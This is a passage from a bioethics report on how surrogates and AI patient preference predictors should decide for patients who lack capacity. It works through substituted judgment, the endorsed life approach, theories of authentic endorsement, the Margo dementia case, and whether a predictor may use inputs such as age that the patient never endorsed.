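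But the surrogate must also hold other things fixed, and Broström, Johansson and Nielsen argue in *What the patient would have decided* (2007) that substituted judgment, as usually stated, gives no guidance on which. It leaves open how competent the imagined patient is, what she believes and feels, and the circumstances in which she decides.

Suppose Jane's children know four things about her. On the way to hospital she still had capacity, but she was terrified and fighting for breath, and would have agreed to anything. At 70, in good health and clear about what she wanted, she would have refused a ventilator. She usually made medical decisions by following her doctor's advice. And a friend recently persuaded her, mistakenly, that Catholics must accept any treatment that might save their lives. Catholic teaching allows patients to refuse treatment whose burdens are out of proportion to its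 likely benefit.

| The Jane whom the surrogate imagines | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Jane when she last had capacity | Ventilator |
| Jane at the height of her powers | No ventilator |
| Jane deciding as she characteristically did | Whatever the doctor recommends |
| Jane calm, well informed and right about her Church | Probably no ventilator |

Broström lists all four ways of completing the question. The children could know everything about their mother and still not know which row to use. Better software would not settle it either, because the developers of a P4 for Jane would have to decide how much influence to give to what she wrote at 70 and what she wrote last month. In deciding that, they would be choosing a row, perhaps without noticing.

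The same gap affects the tests of accuracy. They record what people actually prefer in hypothetical situations, while the standard concerns what the patient would prefer in her actual situation. Broström goes further and argues that surrogates should aim at the choice the patient would make under favorable conditions, when she has the facts, has thought the matter through and is free from undue pressure. Surrogates might be better at identifying that choice than at guessing answers on a form, but no study Broström cites shows this. The proposal also has a drawback, because a son who wants his mother on a ventilator can always claim that she would have agreed if she had thought about it longer.

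### The life she endorsed

Phillips and Wendler respond that a surrogate should instead choose the option that best promotes the life the patient valued for herself, including the influence she wanted to have on other people. They call this the *endorsed life* approach. People tend to choose in line with what they value, so what the patient would have chosen is usually good evidence of the life she valued, but sometimes it is bad evidence.

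The main example is an unconscious patient who needs intravenous antibiotics but always refused needles. If she refused them because her religion holds that nobody should invade the body, the surrogate has a strong moral reason to decline the antibiotics. If she refused them because of a phobia that she thought baseless and wished she could overcome, her past refusals are no reason to decline the antibiotics. Another patient habitually misjudged probabilities and would have misunderstood the risks of his treatment too, but a surrogate doesn't respect him by copying that misunderstanding.

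The needle case is a problem for every predictor described so far. A system that had learned the woman's history would predict with high confidence that she would refuse, and the prediction would count as accurate whether she refused out of religious conviction or phobia. But to apply the endorsed life approach, a surrogate has to know why she refused.

The phobic patient's case is also a little awkward for Phillips and Wendler. Doctors must accept her refusal while she has capacity, but an hour after she loses consciousness, they may put in the drip. The rules change suddenly when she loses capacity, which is what seemed so odd in the Alzheimer's case. Phillips and Wendler can explain the change because they separate respect for *liberty*, which means leaving a person's own decisions alone, from respect for the life she values. Liberty protects even foolish choices, but only while she can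 make them, whereas her values count both before and after she loses consciousness. Still, a patient might be alarmed to learn that her doctors were waiting for her to lose consciousness so that they could treat her.

This approach removes much of the indeterminacy. The surrogate asks what Jane actually valued while she had capacity, going by her latest values if they changed, and doesn't have to invent the conditions of an imaginary choice. Phillips and Wendler also accept that a person's values often don't single out one option. A person's idea of a good life doesn't settle which of five favourite restaurants to go to, and guessing which socks an unconscious patient would have put on does her no good. A surrogate who faces several options that fit the patient's life equally well can't choose wrongly among them, which may make the job less frightening. But if Jane valued both her independence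 and her duty to accept the life God gave her, and never ranked them, her son and daughter may each be defending an option that fits. Neither would then be mistaken, and the doctors still wouldn't know what to do.

Rebecca Dresser and Ho Mun Chan doubted that any of this was new. Dresser thought that surrogates and doctors would respond to much the same concerns whichever interpretation they officially followed. In *Clarifying and defending the endorsed life approach to surrogate decision-making* (2015), Phillips and Wendler agree that people often understand the standard this way already, but argue that applying it need not involve asking what the patient would decide. Dresser is probably right about most bedside decisions, since a sensible daughter would never refuse antibiotics for a parent just because the parent's phobia would have led them to refuse. The difference matters more for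 software, because its developers have to specify the target.

### Does a hypothetical choice have any authority?

Both targets assume that a stand-in can respect the autonomy of someone who is deciding nothing. Broström asked whether the usual reasons for letting people make their own choices also support following a choice nobody made. Making decisions feels good and develops a person's ability to make them. People are often the best judges of their own interests. Some philosophers hold that choosing freely, or being accountable for what one chooses, is valuable in itself. Broström argues that when the choice is only hypothetical, each of these values is either absent or needs a separate argument to show that it is present. Jane isn't practising or enjoying making decisions when her son guesses her choice correctly. Her supposed answer may reflect some of her knowledge of her own interests,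 but that makes it evidence of what is good for her, not an instruction.

Broström argues instead that asking what the patient would have wanted expresses respect for her as someone with a perspective of her own. On this account, a surrogate who asks sincerely and gets it wrong has done the patient no moral harm. This may be too kind to surrogates, because it is hard to believe that his sister's bad luck was the only thing that went wrong for Chris.

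Phillips and Wendler concede part of the point with the example of an unconscious accident victim. Doctors could avoid interfering with him by leaving him on a trolley in the corridor, but this would not respect his liberty, because he has no decisions for them to leave alone. Phillips and Wendler infer that the doctors should respect his autonomy in another sense, by treating him according to his own values.

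Marco Annoni's *It Is Not About Autonomy*, a 2025 critique of the P4, denies that this other sense is respect for autonomy at all. In their reply, *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (2025), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues say he challenges the assumptions that respecting a patient's autonomy requires only satisfying her treatment preferences, and that a patient without capacity still has autonomy for a surrogate to respect. Annoni's test case is a doctor who secretly gives a placebo to a patient *with* capacity, reasonably assuming that she would prefer it. If acting on someone's presumed values were enough to respect her autonomy, the doctor would have respected hers. The doctor plainly hasn't, so Annoni concludes that respect for autonomy requires the person's own explicit and specific consent. The P4 could still help relatives honor who the patient is, but honoring her identity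 is a separate value.

Earp and colleagues say they do not hold the first assumption. They agree that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences, and know of nobody who seriously argues otherwise. On the second, they answer that they meant the patient's former autonomy and never claimed that she still has any. In the placebo case the patient can choose, so her choice takes priority and deceiving her undermines it. They hold that autonomy can be respected to different degrees. A decision that follows the values a patient held when she had capacity respects her autonomy less than her own consent would, but more than a decision based only on what other people think best for her.

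This deals with the placebo case, but Earp and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that Annoni's condition would also condemn practices that most bioethicists accept. Their examples are advance directives, broad consent to research on stored tissue, repeat prescriptions and the emergency treatment of unconscious patients. In the first three, the patient did agree to something. These examples show that consent can be old or general, but not that a predicted choice can replace it. Emergency treatment goes ahead without any choice by the patient, but doctors can justify it by her best interests.

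The remaining disagreement is mostly about how strong a reason Jane's children have to follow her values. If doing so respects her autonomy, they have a reason to do it even if it somewhat harms her medical interests. If it only honors her identity, they still have a reason, though perhaps a weaker one.

### How much the answer should count

The philosopher Daniel Brudney argued in 2009 that self-determination is absent in these cases and that the stand-in's concern should be *authenticity*, continuing the life of a particular person. *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* summarises his view as asking what the patient would want done, which may differ from what she would choose at a given moment. Brudney's approach is close to the endorsed life approach, but it looks to the life she led rather than the one she endorsed. Phillips and Wendler illustrate the difference with a man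 who loved his family but, under the stress of medical decisions, lost his temper and ignored their interests, and always apologised afterwards. Continuing his life as he led it would mean ignoring their interests again.

Brudney's later article, *Substituted Judgment and the Paradigm Case Mistake* (2025), is about how strongly authenticity should bind a surrogate. Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025), in *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, the editorial published with it, set out the argument. Brudney compares two unconscious Jehovah's Witnesses, neither of whom would accept a transfusion. One has been devout for many years. The other converted recently, is not especially devout and has belonged to several faiths. The usual standard gives their hypothetical refusals equal weight. Brudney thinks the weight should depend on four things:

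- how stable the patient's values were over time,
- how well they fitted together at any one time,
- how far the patient affirmed them on reflection,
- how committed the patient was to them.

The refusal is close to decisive for the devout man. For the convert it may count for rather little, and other considerations, such as the good of staying alive, may outweigh it. The mistake in Brudney's title is to treat every patient like the devout man.

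This is partly right. If both men were awake, doctors would have to respect both refusals because of the men's sovereignty. While they are unconscious, only non-alienation is at stake, and that comes in degrees. But Phillips and Wendler hold that respecting people includes respecting their changes of mind, and on their approach the convert's faith should count however new it was, if he had sincerely embraced it. A doctor who thinks refusing blood is foolish will also find it easy to judge that the convert was not really committed. Brudney's scale would need a safeguard against that, such as a rule that the refusal stands unless there is good evidence of wavering.

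Moore and colleagues mostly side with Brudney. They worry that clinicians ask what the patient would say because the answer makes things easier for the staff and the family. They also ask whether, if accuracy is a fiction, there might still be value in agonising over the question together. There may be, especially for the children, and a predictor that answered in seconds might deprive them of it. But after the conversation, Jane's doctors still have to decide whether to start the ventilator.

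### People with no settled preference

In 2014 the psychiatrist Scott Kim argued against the proposal for a population-based predictor, saying that a sizeable minority of people may have no preference to predict. Earp and colleagues allowed in 2024 that Kim might also be right about accuracy, and that surrogates may already predict about as well as anyone can. Research on how wishes change gives Kim's view some support. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review of studies of end-of-life wishes in which most patients' preferences were stable, but about 30% changed unpredictably. A preference that changes is still a preference, so this figure doesn't show how many people have none, but it does suggest that people form some of the views they give in questionnaires while filling them in.

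If Jane never had a view about ventilators, "what she would have chosen" means whatever answer she would have given if someone had pressed her. That answer might have depended on who asked and in what order they described the risks. Respecting her former autonomy doesn't seem to require reproducing it.

Kim's other point is that many people express their autonomy by entrusting decisions to those they love. Suppose Jane used to tell her children, "You'll know what to do." She might have meant that they knew her wishes, in which case they should try to work out what she wanted. Or she might have meant that she trusted their judgment, in which case they could choose something she would not have chosen and still do what she asked.

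A defender of the preference-satisfaction view can count this trust as a preference too, and respect it by letting the children decide. This reply is fair, but it changes what the stand-in has to find out. Sharadin's toy predictor could at least show that a man was indifferent between two treatments. But Jane might be indifferent between the treatments and still care a great deal that her children, and nobody else, make the choice.

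### Patients who never had capacity

The courts that asked what a man would have done with his money soon asked the same about people who had never been able to manage money. Broström notes that the only possible evidence in such cases was what a reasonable person would want. American courts did the same with medical decisions. A 1977 Massachusetts decision that helped establish the wording surrogates now follow concerned Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with leukaemia who had been profoundly intellectually disabled all his life. The court asked what he would have decided if he were competent, although he had never made a decision of that kind.

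Children have never been competent to make such decisions either, but most of them will be. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, ask whether a predictor could use the preferences they will have then. Their example is Hannah, a 12-year-old whose heart is failing after leukaemia treatment. She refuses a transplant, although she knows that she will probably die within months without one. In the real case behind the example, the girl later accepted the transplant and at 18 said she was glad she had changed her mind. A system that had predicted this might seem to give her doctors the same reason to operate that a P4 would give them to follow Jane's wishes.

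Wilkinson and colleagues think the wishes of Hannah's future adult self would not justify overruling her. An adult with capacity has a stake in what happens to her if she loses that capacity, so it makes sense to let her earlier wishes decide her care then. Hannah's adult self does not exist yet and has no authority over a child of 12. She may never exist unless Hannah has the operation, and they find it incoherent to overrule Hannah on the authority of someone who would not exist unless the doctors overruled her.

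It is also unclear whether the system should predict what adult Hannah would choose if she could come back and decide, or what she will be glad of later. These may differ because the treatment will have helped to make her who she is. Some choices are self-reinforcing, since a teenager may build an identity around the path she took and later endorse it for that reason. Others are self-negating, when every option is bad and people regret whichever they took. The evidence is also lopsided, because children who refuse treatment and die leave no opinion about it.

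So Wilkinson and colleagues use predicted future preferences only as evidence about a child's best interests. They think these predictions are most useful for adolescents who have partial capacity now and are likely to gain full capacity. Even for them, a figure such as 80% accuracy means less than it would for an adult. Jane's relatives are trying to make the same prediction as the predictor, so their accuracy can be compared. Hannah's parents and doctors are judging what would be good for her, so there is no common score on which to compare their judgment with the predictor's.

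If an older adolescent already has capacity, then on the usual view about adults she has a right to be wrong. Doctors could tell her about a prediction that she will regret her choice, but it would not justify overruling her. Some courts have nonetheless ordered blood transfusions for adolescents who seemed to have capacity, and anyone who accepts those rulings could also use a prediction of regret to support overruling her.

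Some children will never have capacity, because of a severe impairment or because they will die before they develop capacity. Data from children who grow up without such conditions would be a poor guide to what these children value, and no one could check the predictions. A system could try to predict something more modest, such as whether a young man with a moderate cognitive impairment who refuses an operation today will later wish he had had it. Wilkinson and colleagues would give even that prediction no formal role. They would decide according to his best interests, including what he likes and fears now.

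## What makes a reason a person's own?

One patient refused needles because her religion forbade them, and another refused them because of a phobia she wished she could overcome. Phillips and Wendler would have a surrogate follow the conviction and ignore the phobia. To defend this, they need to explain why the first patient's conviction was her own in a way the second patient's phobia was not. Anyone who proposes an endorsement test has to explain the same thing.

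The view of autonomy most familiar in hospitals includes no test for whether a reason is a person's own. In the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress count a choice as autonomous if the person makes it intentionally, with substantial understanding, and largely free of controlling influences. Walker (2008), in *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy*, thinks this wrongly includes choices like Desiree's. Desiree is a committed feminist who believes that cosmetic surgery is wrong, but she has an overwhelming desire for breast implants. The desire horrifies her, yet she goes to see a surgeon about them. She understands the operation, nobody is pressuring her and she isn't ill, so her choice counts as autonomous even though she is hardly running her own life in making it.

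Jane may have a motive of this kind. Suppose she nursed her mother-in-law for years, and often told her daughter afterwards that she never wanted to be a burden on anyone. The daughter now gives this as a reason to refuse the ventilator, which might leave Jane dependent on others. Whether it was Jane's own reason or just a dread she couldn't overcome depends partly on facts about Jane and partly on which theory of endorsement the daughter uses.

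### What each theory requires a stand-in to know

Most later work starts from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Watson replied in *Free Agency* (1975) and reprinted both papers in *Free Will* (1982). In Frankfurt's terms, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a *second-order desire* is a desire to have or not to have some desire. Someone who wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act has a *second-order volition*. A person can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. For example, Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving to understand them, but who has no wish to take the drug.

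Frankfurt compares three addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain. When he takes the drug anyway, he can truthfully say that he did so against his will. Like an animal or a very young child, the wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. He couldn't stop even if he wanted to, but he has made the desire his own.

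Frankfurt lets people form second-order volitions for any reason, even capriciously, so Jane's daughter could leave aside whether it was sensible to dread being a burden. She would have to find out whether Jane wanted that dread to settle decisions like this one, or thought it foolish pride and wished she could accept help gracefully. This is hard to find out because, as Wakeman points out in *Autonomy, second-order states, and critical reflection*, the same behaviour fits several descriptions of what a person wants to want, and psychologists doubt how well people can observe their own minds.

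Watson thinks a desire's source matters, not its level. A mother may feel a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, and a losing squash player may want to smash his opponent's face with the racquet, though neither sees anything good in doing it. For Watson, to *value* something is roughly to count it, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as part of a good and defensible life. Some motives look like values but aren't. A man brought up to think divorce is wicked may feel guilty at the thought of it even though he now sees no justification for staying married. Jane's dread could be like his guilt. To tell, her daughter would need to know what Jane said about the dread when she was calm, and whether she defended it or only felt it.

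*Personal Autonomy* (Vice, 1999) sets out two conditions from Gerald Dworkin (not the Ronald Dworkin who wrote about dementia). *Authenticity* requires a person to identify with her desires and values after critical reflection. *Procedural independence* requires that no influence has made that identification alien to her. So the daughter would need to know some of Jane's history, including whether Jane ever thought critically about not being a burden and who was trying to influence her when she did.

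Michael Bratman starts from the fact that people make plans and stick to them. On his view, a desire is a person's own when she has a settled policy of treating it as a reason when she deliberates, and no other policy of hers conflicts with that one. Jane might show such a policy by turning down her daughter's spare room and paying a stranger to do her shopping, giving the same explanation each time. Evidence of a policy is probably the easiest kind for a family to find, because a policy affects many decisions over many years. But if Jane had never explained her choices, a relative could mistake a habit for a policy.

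Under John Christman's test, as Carter (2022) describes it in *Advance Directives*, a desire or value is not a person's own if she would deeply repudiate it after reflecting on it in a variety of circumstances. Christman also considers how she came to have it. The reflection must be free of "constriction, pathology, or manipulation", but it can be hypothetical. To apply this test, the daughter would have to know how Jane acquired her dread, and then judge how Jane would have reacted if she had reflected on its origin.

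These theories can disagree about the same person. Walker describes Tim, who is 30 and has a colon cancer that doctors can very probably cure. He refuses treatment because he has lost his taste for living. A psychiatrist finds no depression and expects the phase to pass within a year or so. Tim agrees that he would have accepted treatment a month ago and would accept it next year, but doesn't see why that should matter now. His doctors will have to accept the refusal while he is awake, but suppose he had told only his sister and then fallen unconscious, leaving her to decide. If Tim is content to let his present wish move him, it counts as his own by Frankfurt's standard. It probably doesn't by Bratman's, since a mood a few weeks old is hardly a settled policy, and it seems to fail Christman's, because Tim would disown it in most of the circumstances in which he might reflect. His sister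 would do better with Bratman's or Christman's standard here, since under Frankfurt's she would have to follow whatever desire Tim wanted to act on that week.

### Who endorses the endorser?

Suppose Jane did want her dread of being a burden to guide her. If that second wish makes the dread her own, something must make the second wish her own too, and a third wish would raise the question again. Frankfurt says that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" stop people from adding further wishes for ever, but he thinks a person can stop without being arbitrary. Someone who wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work has made a decisive commitment. If a friend asks whether he wants to want that, he can properly answer that the question does not arise.

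Watson calls this reply lame, unless it means that the commitment made the desire the person's own all along. A second-order desire is only another desire, and the person may not care whether it prevails over the others. In his account, people mostly ask which course of action is worth pursuing, rather than inspecting their desires. Jane could disown some of her values, but only by relying on her other values. If she disowned them all at once, she would have no point of view to judge from.

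Later writers found other stopping points. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes "structural" theories, including Frankfurt's and Bratman's, from "procedural" ones, including Gerald Dworkin's and Christman's. Roughly, in structural theories, whether a desire is a person's own depends only on how her attitudes are arranged, while in procedural theories it also depends on how she came to have the desire. *The Need for Authenticity-Based Autonomy in Medical Ethics* (White 2017) describes theories that replace second-order desires with a person's enduring values, beliefs and desires. In these theories, they make up the self, so it makes no sense to ask whether they are true to it.

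Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp pointed out a problem with that answer in 1986. People make perfectly good choices that are out of character, and a choice of washing powder may have nothing to do with anyone's enduring values. White responds by consulting those values only when the stakes are high and someone disputes the choice. In such cases doctors are apt to find a patient competent when she agrees with them and incompetent when she refuses. Asking whether the refusal fits her own values gives them something to check besides their own opinion. This seems right for a patient who is awake, since an unusual choice that fits her values gets more protection. But a stand-in has no choice of hers to protect, so he can't allow for the times she would have chosen out of character.

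The regress is probably a smaller problem for Jane's daughter than for Frankfurt, because Jane reflected on her desires only so far, and her daughter has evidence of only some of that reflection. Conflict among Jane's desires is more likely to be a difficulty. Frankfurt allows that second-order desires can conflict so badly that a person has no second-order volition at all. If Jane was proud of her independence and also ashamed of that pride, no further evidence would show which side she was on.

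### Endorsement formed under pressure

Watson raises another objection in his introduction to *Free Will*. The citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* might have second-order volitions that work perfectly well, but their desires match those volitions because their rulers conditioned them to be content. Watson admits in a footnote that the objection applies to his own theory too. Less extreme cases are common. Philosophers call desires that people have adjusted to fit their options *adaptive preferences*. If Jane grew up in a family where women gave care and were ashamed to need it, she might have wanted never to be a burden because no other wish was available to her.

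Gerald Dworkin's requirement of procedural independence is meant for such cases, but Vice argues that some people meet both of his conditions and still aren't autonomous. Christman's test has a similar gap, because someone whose upbringing thoroughly instilled a value might learn exactly how she came to hold it and still not feel alienated from it.

One remedy is to rule out certain values by their content, so that nobody could count as autonomously valuing her own subservience. Freyenhagen (2015) describes the usual objection that only a content-neutral account can leave room for many ways of life and avoid unwarranted paternalism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have deemed members of oppressed groups non-autonomous for failing to meet some set of criteria. Under such a rule, a woman whose upbringing had limited her life could also lose her say in decisions at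 the end of her life.

The danger is greater with a stand-in, because the person can't object. Jane's son, who wants the ventilator, could call her selflessness a product of sexism and set it aside. But upbringing explains most of anyone's values, including Jane's faith, so it can't be enough reason to reject one. A better rule would be to set the value aside only if there were some sign that Jane herself had come to resent what people expected of her, such as a remark that she wished she had let her children do more for her. Under this rule, a stand-in will sometimes follow a value that Jane would have dropped had she been freer, but without it relatives could dismiss whichever of her values they dislike.

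### Values nobody put into words

Watson concedes that it is "something of a fiction" that most people have articulate conceptions of the good. Frankfurt says endorsement needn't involve deliberation, since some people who want to be kind are kind without giving it any thought. If a reason counted as a person's own only when she had considered and approved it, many people would have few reasons of their own, and a stand-in would have almost no basis for deciding on their behalf.

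Endorsement can therefore be *actual* or *hypothetical*, depending on whether the person did reflect or only would have reached a certain view if she had. It can also be stronger or weaker, depending on whether she accepts something as a reason or merely doesn't reject it. For Jane's wish not to be a burden, the possibilities are:

| | Accepts it as a reason | Does not reject it |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual** | She thought about it and told her daughter it should count | She lived by it for years and never disowned it |
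| **Hypothetical** | If she thought about it, she would agree that it should count | If she thought about it, she would not disown it |

Gerald Dworkin requires actual acceptance. Christman requires only that the person would not reject the value on reflection, which is the weakest requirement of the four. The difference affects which considerations a stand-in may use. Suppose Jane never thought about the fact that a patient with a breathing tube can't swallow, so she could not receive Communion by mouth. She would surely accept this as a reason, but it fails any test that requires actual endorsement. Her children might also consider which hospital her friends could reach most easily. Jane might neither call this a reason of hers nor mind that they considered it, in which case it would pass only a test of non-rejection.

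Under a strict test of which reasons were hers, the children have only a handful of remarks to work from, some of them decades old. A looser test that excludes little beyond what would have offended her leaves more of the decision to their own judgment. Hypothetical acceptance, which asks whether she would have accepted a reason, seems the most useful compromise for surrogates, provided they can point to something in her life that suggests she would have.

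Ronald Dworkin takes the strictest view in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), arguing that a person's past autonomy binds others only through a decision she actually made about the circumstances she is now in. He thinks autonomy exists so that people can shape their own lives, rather than have others shape lives for them that seem in character. Guesses about what she would have wanted are therefore useful only for working out her best interests. On this view, Earp and colleagues are mistaken to think that a well-founded prediction respects Jane's former autonomy, because she made no decision that others could carry out.

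### Margo

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he called Margo. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in what looked like random order and didn't seem to remember names. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin imagines that Margo had signed a directive years earlier refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. He asks whether doctors should follow it now that she needs such treatment.

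Dworkin would follow a directive that a patient made before becoming seriously demented, even if the patient now wants something else. In his 1986 article, he argues that autonomy protects the capacity to shape one's life by one's own convictions, even if one uses it badly. If people should make their own decisions only because they know their own interests best, nobody would let a smoker smoke who agrees that it is bad for him. Dworkin thinks seriously demented people have lost the capacity to shape their lives by their convictions. Because the patient exercised that capacity in making the directive, it prevails over what the patient wants now.

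Dworkin supports this with the case of a Jehovah's Witness who has formally refused transfusions. After an accident leaves him deranged, the man begs for blood, but he will be appalled when he recovers if he gets it. Dworkin would withhold it. In another version, the man is in his right mind and begs for blood because, facing death, he finds that he wants to live. Dworkin would give him the transfusion, even though doctors are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. Since the man would regret the transfusion in both versions, Dworkin concludes that the man's capacity when he asks must make the difference.

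*Life's Dominion* adds an argument from Margo's own good. People have *experiential interests* in things they enjoy, and *critical interests* in things that make their lives better as a whole. Margo enjoys her days, but she can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so her critical interests are the ones she expressed in the directive. Dworkin therefore thinks her welfare and autonomy both favor letting her die. He admits that many people would be outraged to see doctors deny a patient care she is pleading for, and that they might be unable to do it.

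In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Rebecca Dresser (1995) argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. According to Carter, she also objects that people sign directives without knowing what living with dementia is like or what treatments will exist, and that many people take life a day at a time, without an overall view of its shape. In 2018 Dresser added that society's duties to protect people with disabilities are a further reason to limit what a directive can do. Her point about ignorance is strong against a directive signed out of fear but weaker against one signed by someone who had nursed a parent through dementia.

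Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts much of Dworkin's framework but denies his claim about what dementia patients have lost. Many can still value things, and valuing is more than wanting. As Carter summarises Jaworska's view, a person who values something thinks she is right to do so, ties it to her sense of her own worth, and cares about it for more than the experience it gives her. A patient who can do this can have present opinions about her critical interests and has a claim to respect for her autonomy, even if other people have to work out how to put her values into practice. In one of Jaworska's examples, a person with dementia badly wants a new truck but doesn't see that buying it would endanger his grandchildren's financial security, which he values. A stand-in who refuses the truck for that reason respects him. Jaworska's distinction between valuing and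 wanting is close to Watson's, but it doesn't require the patient to have a considered picture of the good life.

How far this helps Margo depends on whether she thinks it matters that she paints, or would feel diminished if she stopped. She plainly enjoys painting, but Firlik didn't report on either of these, though someone could have looked into them while she was alive. *Remaining True to Ourselves* describes a related view, on which a person's present perspective has a certain standing if they can value things, care about them or find meaning in them. Margo may well meet that standard, if she paints every day because she cares about painting.

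Carter tries to settle the case with Christman's test. She would have stand-ins follow the patient's authentic preferences, meaning those the patient wouldn't feel alienated from on reflection. She argues that because the reflection can be hypothetical, a surrogate can do it for Margo if Margo can't, though she concedes that Christman probably didn't intend this. The surrogate should imagine today's Margo with the ability to reflect, not the woman who signed the directive, who knew nothing of the life she was refusing. Emily Walsh gives related support in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, arguing that dementia transforms a person and that the new preferences it brings are legitimate. Because today's Margo is steadily content, Carter concludes that she would disown the directive and that doctors should save her.

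Carter treats the deranged Jehovah's Witness differently from Margo because the Witness will recover and repudiate his plea, whereas Margo never will. But Dworkin designed his pair of cases to show that later repudiation isn't what matters. Anyone who would give blood to the clear-headed Witness, knowing he will later be appalled, needs another reason to treat Margo and the deranged man differently.

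The other problem is that the test may favor neither side. A Margo who could reflect might feel alienated from neither her contentment nor her directive. She could say that she is happy and that she still doesn't want her life to end this way. Carter answers that nothing in Margo's present behaviour suggests such a thought, and that a surrogate shouldn't invent one. But Margo has lost the ability to have that thought, so its absence is little evidence of what she would think if she could reflect again. Her contentment is good evidence that she isn't suffering, which is a strong welfare reason to treat her, but it is weaker evidence of what she would endorse.

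Carter's handling of harder cases is more persuasive, because there she looks at why the patient signed. Suppose Margo had refused resuscitation for two reasons. She didn't want to live with dementia longer than necessary, and she didn't want to be hurt by a procedure that rarely works on frail people when she could die peacefully. Carter would drop the first reason, given how Margo now lives, but nothing suggests that Margo has stopped minding pain, so the refusal stands. Similarly, if someone refused an operation because it would leave her incontinent, a diagnosis of dementia doesn't show that she has stopped caring about incontinence. Episodes of incontinence that didn't bother her would be some evidence that she no longer minds.

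Carter therefore wants people to record their reasons when they make a directive. The record would help Dworkin's side as well as hers. If Margo signed because she expected to be miserable, she was wrong about the facts, and even a defender of her past autonomy could doubt that she meant to refuse treatment while happy. If she signed so that her savings would go to her grandchildren rather than to years of care, her happiness doesn't affect that reason. Her doctors can't tell which reason she had if the directive reads only "no life-saving treatment".

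## Must a stand-in rely only on reasons the person endorses?

Suppose Jane's children agree that her faith gave her reasons of her own, because she had thought about it and accepted it. They also agree that her age did not, because she never thought of herself as old and would have resented anyone who decided for her on that basis. Under the endorsement test, a stand-in should base the decision on her faith and not on her age. A population-based predictor would use both if both helped predict what patients choose.

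The example of Jane comes from the philosopher Stephen John, who objected to preference predictors on these grounds in 2014 and again in 2018. Funer and Hempeler list this among the objections that critics keep raising against both the P4 and the PPP. In John's version, Jane grew up among churchgoers, later reflected on their religion and decided that it was true. He thinks she acts autonomously when she follows it, even if she admits that her upbringing made her receptive to it. Suppose an algorithm uses her religious upbringing to predict correctly what she would want in a complicated case that she has never considered. John thinks this respects her autonomy, and that Jane might happily use the algorithm herself to work out what she thinks. If the algorithm reaches the same correct answer from her age, he thinks it does not respect her autonomy, because her age does not "mesh" with the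 way she understands herself.

### The strong form and the weak form

Critics have stated a strong and a weak form of the test. The strong form allows a stand-in to use a fact about the person only if she would accept it as a reason for or against one of the options. The weak form allows any fact about her that she would not reject as a basis for the decision. The two differ in that the weak form also allows facts that leave her indifferent.

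In their 2024 proposal for the P4, Earp and colleagues attribute to John the strong form, on which a decision may draw only on reasons, values and evidence that the patient took into account or would have. They credit Collin O'Neil with the idea that a prediction should rest on information that the patient would see as properly related to how her preferences formed, or at least would not reject as inappropriate. O'Neil's condition allows more information, because Jane can agree that her upbringing shaped her preferences without ever having treated it as a reason to accept or refuse a ventilator.

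Taken literally, the strong form would rule out even the prediction that John approves of. Jane's reason for accepting a ventilator might be that God gave her life and she must not throw it away. Her upbringing explains why she believes this, but it isn't her reason, and neither is a database entry listing her as Catholic. The strong form makes sense only if it also allows facts that indicate a reason the person has, as going to Mass every week roughly indicates Jane's beliefs. It would not indicate those beliefs in someone who goes to please her husband.

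### Two patients and three inputs

E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and David Wendler, bioethicists who reject the test, contrast Jane with a nominal Catholic who is active in the American Association of Retired Persons. This report calls her Marion and assumes that she is also 84. She hasn't been to Mass since her wedding and would be irritated to be classed as a Catholic, but she thinks a woman her age has good reason to refuse treatment she would have accepted at 50. Both women were born in the Midwest and have never given it any thought. A predictor that uses religion, age and place of birth would fare as follows.

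| May the stand-in use it? | Jane, strong form | Jane, weak form | Marion, strong form | Marion, weak form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Age | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Place of birth | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The weak form admits the fact that has least to do with either woman, simply because neither of them minds it.

Applying the test can change what happens to Jane. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 35% of weekly Mass-goers would refuse the ventilator. The figure is 45% among those born in the Midwest, and 55% among those who are also over 80. The strong form lets a predictor use only the 35% figure and the weak form lets it use the 45% figure, so under either form it predicts that Jane would accept. With all three facts, it predicts that she would refuse. Of every 100 patients who share all three facts with Jane, a hospital that applied either form of the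 test would put 55 on a ventilator against their wishes, while a hospital that ignored the test would withhold the ventilator from 45 who wanted it.

Sharadin calls the question of which inputs to allow the "scope" problem, and it is one reason several reasonable models can disagree about the same patient. An attraction of the endorsement test is that it settles this question by the patient's own outlook, so nobody at the hospital can choose inputs to suit the answer they want. But the staff have to know that outlook. People who know that Jane took her faith seriously and hated any mention of her age already know a good deal about her, and need a predictor less than most. If nobody knows the patient, the staff can't apply the strong form of the test at all, and under the weak form they could use every input because they would know of no objection to any. Jardas and colleagues think a predictor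 is most valuable, and least objectionable, for these patients.

John's conclusion is milder than the strong form suggests. He thinks most predictors would mix endorsed and unendorsed inputs, and so would not *fully* respect autonomy. But he also thinks that giving patients what they prefer is an important part of respecting their autonomy, and may be a good reason to use such a predictor anyway. He treats endorsement as one consideration among others, which a hospital could weigh against the ten extra patients in every hundred.

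### Reasons and evidence

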